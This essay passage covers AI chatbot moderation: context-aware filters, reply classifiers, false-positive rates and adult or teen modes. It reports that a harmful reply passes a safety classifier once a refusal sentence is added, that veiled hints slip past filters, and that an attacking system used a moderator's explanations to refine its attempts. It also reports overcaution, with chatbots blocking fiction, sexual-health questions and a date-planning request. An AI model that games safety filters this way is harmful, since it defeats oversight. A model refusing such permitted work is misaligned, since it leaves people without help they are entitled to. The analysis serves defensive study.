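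Reading context also takes a lot of computation. If a moderator rereads the last 50 lines whenever a new one arrives, it processes each line 50 times, and Roblox handles billions of messages a day. The researchers suggest closely monitoring only players whose messages the ordinary filter has repeatedly masked, since a small number of players sent most of the offensive messages. This makes sense for persistent offenders, but someone who hints skilfully from the start may never trigger the ordinary filter and so escape close monitoring.

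Chatbots have an advantage here because they already process the conversation to answer it. A company could use the same model, or a smaller one that reuses its computation, to check whether the exchange as a whole has become sexual or hostile.

Some systems combine this kind of judgement with continual updates. In *Lattice* (Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote safety rules from 100 labelled conversations, tested them in simulated chats, broadened rules that missed harm and narrowed rules that blocked harmless text. The process began with 23 rules and ended with six. In a later stage, the system looked for conversations that a general safety check flagged but that triggered none of its own rules, used another model to write variations on them, and revised the rules to match. Its F1 score on a new subject rose by seven points. That stage used only 100 conversations,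 so the gain may amount to fewer than ten correct decisions. Everyone involved in the study works for the company that built the system.

### Checking the reply as well

A filter on the chatbot's reply can catch a crude reply without detecting the user's hint. Young cites earlier research in which WildGuard, a safety model that can check both prompts and replies, cut the jailbreak success rate from 80% to 2.4%.

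Reply filters also have weaknesses. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined the data used to train WildGuard and found 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled "unharmful". Those labels are expected, since refusals are usually harmless, but a model trained on this data can learn to treat a reply with refusal language as safe, whatever else the reply contains. Feng and colleagues call this the refusal-cue shortcut.

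One study tested nine safety models by adding a sentence of refusal to harmful replies and leaving everything else unchanged. WildGuard had originally caught 67.4% of the harmful replies. For 37.7% of all the replies, at least one of three added refusals changed its verdict from harmful to harmless, so more than half of its correct detections were vulnerable. Unrelated sentences changed the verdict for only 0.7%. The effect also appeared when the refusal came in the middle or at the end of the reply, and smaller models were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family.

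This shortcut can matter even if nobody is trying to fool the filter. Franco found that replies from Claude models can open with a refusal or an educational framing and still supply the forbidden material. A reply filter that uses the shortcut might let those replies through.

The problem looks fixable. Two models trained on more varied safe replies, including offers of other help and explanations of the danger, were barely more sensitive to refusals than to unrelated sentences. In seven others, Feng and colleagues found and suppressed a few internal components that carried the shortcut. The average share of harmful replies that these models missed only after a refusal was added fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the models remained about as good at recognising genuine refusals.

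None of this helps when both sides of the conversation stay veiled.

### Weighing an innocent reading against a harmful one

Some moderation models now reason about what a user might mean before judging a prompt. In one method, the model develops the strongest harmless interpretation, then the strongest harmful one, and decides which the prompt supports better. For the sentence about hard work, it would weigh sincere praise against sarcasm. Without the report, it should choose praise, so the model still needs context even when it reasons this way.

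Writing out this reasoning for every message is slow. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes a model trained to do it internally. The model keeps separate internal slots for the harmless reading, the harmful reading and the comparison, and processes them all in one pass. It can write out an explanation afterwards if a reviewer wants one. When handling one prompt at a time, it ran 19.4 times as fast as the model it learned from, which writes out all its reasoning.

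The fast model was about as accurate as its teacher, but the benefit of reasoning is less clear. After training on WildGuard's data, it had an F1 score of 88.9 on new prompts from the same collection, the same as WildGuard, which doesn't reason. On real user prompts from *ToxicChat*, it scored 69.3, while another non-reasoning filter trained on the same data scored 61.7. Reasoning may therefore help with unfamiliar prompts, though the two filters also differ in other ways.

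The choice of training data mattered more. When Islam and colleagues trained their model on *ToxicChat* itself, its score on that test rose from 69.3 to 83.7. They report no separate score for implied meaning, so we can't tell how much of the remaining error comes from it.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

A filter can perform well in tests and still be wrong most of the times it blocks something, because harmful messages are rare. Suppose users send a chatbot a million messages, of which 0.9% are harmful. This is the audit's corrected estimate for mistreatment of the assistant, and serves here only as a plausible figure. Suppose also that the filter catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly blocks 4% of the harmless ones:

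| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8,100 | 900 | 9,000 |
| Harmless | 39,640 | 951,360 | 991,000 |
| Total | 47,740 | 952,260 | 1,000,000 |

Of the filter's blocks, 17% are correct (8,100 of 47,740). To raise that to half, the filter would have to cut the share of harmless messages it blocks from 4% to about 0.8%, without missing any more harmful messages.

Tests often hide this problem by including far more harmful text than a real service receives. Half of the 652 conversations in the *Lattice* test were harmful. Broadhurst and colleagues report how much harm each of four filters caught and what share of its flags were correct. If each filter made errors at the same rates on a service where 0.9% of conversations were harmful, the last column shows how often its flags would be correct:

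| Filter | Harmful conversations caught | Correct flags in the test | Correct flags if 0.9% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 32% | 95% | about 15% |
| LlamaGuard | 50% | 98% | about 31% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 93% | 82% | about 4% |
| Lattice | 93% | 90% | about 8% |

Lattice had the best F1 score of the four, but on such a service about twelve of every thirteen flags would be wrong. The real figures could be better, because ordinary conversations may be easier to recognise as harmless than those in the test. Even so, an operator with mostly innocent users might prefer a filter that misses more harmful conversations but wrongly flags fewer harmless ones. The LlamaGuard models were an extreme case in Young's tests, passing 97% to 99% of harmless prompts but catching only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones.

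A second check can improve this trade-off. In the example of a million messages, suppose a slower but better moderator rereads the 47,740 that the first filter would block, and confirms 90% of the harmful ones and releases 90% of the harmless ones. It would block 7,290 harmful messages and 3,964 harmless ones, so about 65% of the final blocks would be correct. The slower moderator would read fewer than 5% of all messages. But misses would rise from 900 to 1,710, and the second check could not catch hints that the first filter had passed.

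If each harmless message had an independent 4% chance of being blocked, someone who sent 20 of them would have a 56% chance of at least one wrongful block. In practice, the risk varies with what users write about. A novelist writing a seduction scene may be blocked several times in an evening, while a user who asks about recipes may never be blocked.

### Fiction, sexual health and ordinary speech

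Lan Gao and colleagues at the University of Chicago studied the published policies of 14 generative AI tools and more than a thousand Reddit posts about moderation. According to the UChicago Department of Computer Science, users generally said the tools were good at blocking obviously malicious requests. But fiction writers complained that the tools blocked violence in historical and fantasy stories, and artists had trouble with ambiguous words. Some users got different decisions on identical requests, and explanations were often too generic to help. One user described being "afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings" and giving up on the tool.

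Reddit posts show that cautious users hold back some harmless requests, which counts of blocked requests leave out. The posts can't be used to estimate how common wrongful blocks are, because people rarely post about a request that went smoothly.

Ordinary romance can also trigger a refusal, as when Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to plan a date in Lai's test. Sex education is especially at risk, because a question about contraception or consent may use the same words as an erotic request. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* predicted that a planned adult setting would allow discussions of sexuality, sexual health and relationships that ChatGPT's safeguards block. If so, those safeguards stop some conversations that many people would consider educational. It is hard to say how often this happens, because a count would need a large set of real questions and agreement on which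 ones deserve an answer.

Young mentions two tests for this kind of error, XSTest and OR-Bench, which measure exaggerated caution in language models. A defence against implied harm should have to pass such a test as well as catch more harm. *EvoHarmBench* does not measure wrongful blocks, and the CITA attack test contained no harmless text, so neither can show whether a stricter moderator would be tolerable to use.

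The Chicago researchers recommend "soft moderation", which replaces some blocks with warnings. This makes sense when most flags are wrong, since a writer can dismiss a mistaken warning. It is less suitable for a request that could harm someone else, because the person making it can dismiss the warning too.

They also want companies to explain their decisions and publish lists of banned terms. That would equally help a novelist who doesn't know why a passage was blocked and someone rewording a hint to get it past the filter. In *EvoHarmBench*, the attacking system used the moderator's reasons to improve its next attempt. A company could reduce this conflict by naming the rule a message seemed to break without identifying the words that triggered the filter.

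### Adult modes and age checks

When a filter blocks consensual sexual fiction between adults, the dispute is often over whether the rule should forbid it. The filter may have classified the request correctly.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced plans for an adult mode in October 2025. It would allow erotica for adults and was due that December, according to Shrivastava in *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*. The company postponed it to the first quarter of 2026, then put it off again without giving a date. A spokesperson said OpenAI still believed in "treating adults like adults" but had higher priorities and needed more time to get the experience right. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the mode still had no launch date as of September 2026 and that the existing limits on erotic content remained.

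An adult mode would give many users less reason to hint, because they could ask openly. It would also remove some of the filter's hardest decisions, such as whether a tender scene is about to become sexual. But the system would have to decide who is an adult, and it could get that wrong too, blocking adults from material they are entitled to or exposing teenagers to material meant for adults.

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction worldwide in January 2026, and Tom's Guide reported complaints from adults who had been classed as teenagers. The company can misclassify fewer adults if it accepts misclassifying more teenagers, or the reverse, much as moving a filter's threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Checking identity documents might reduce both errors, but users would have to give up some privacy, which is a lot to ask of someone already embarrassed about the request.

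While its adult mode was still pending, OpenAI introduced a stricter mode for teenagers. It began enrolling young users automatically on 18 August 2026, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, reports that it applies to every user under 18 whom OpenAI can detect, and rules out romantic language and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings. Banning all romantic language leaves less room for innuendo than banning only sexual content, because the chatbot doesn't have to judge how far a flirtation has gone. If the ban extends to fiction, though, it could also block a harmless love story.

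Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that the teen mode shows OpenAI can switch off harmful features and is choosing to leave them on for adults. This is persuasive for features that adults wouldn't miss, but weaker for sexual and violent fiction, where restrictions can make the product less useful to people who want it for that purpose. The Chicago study found users who already considered those limits too strict.

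The teen mode may not work well enough for teenagers either. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the group, Common Sense Media, reached this conclusion in October 2026 after extensive testing in which the chatbot failed in five key areas. So even people who agree on a strict rule for minors can't assume the chatbot will follow it.

Age settings also do little about hostile text. An adult may reasonably ask for an erotic story, but not for a veiled threat to send to a colleague. A chatbot with an adult mode would still have to recognise a request for such a threat, even though a villain's threat in a novel might use the same words.
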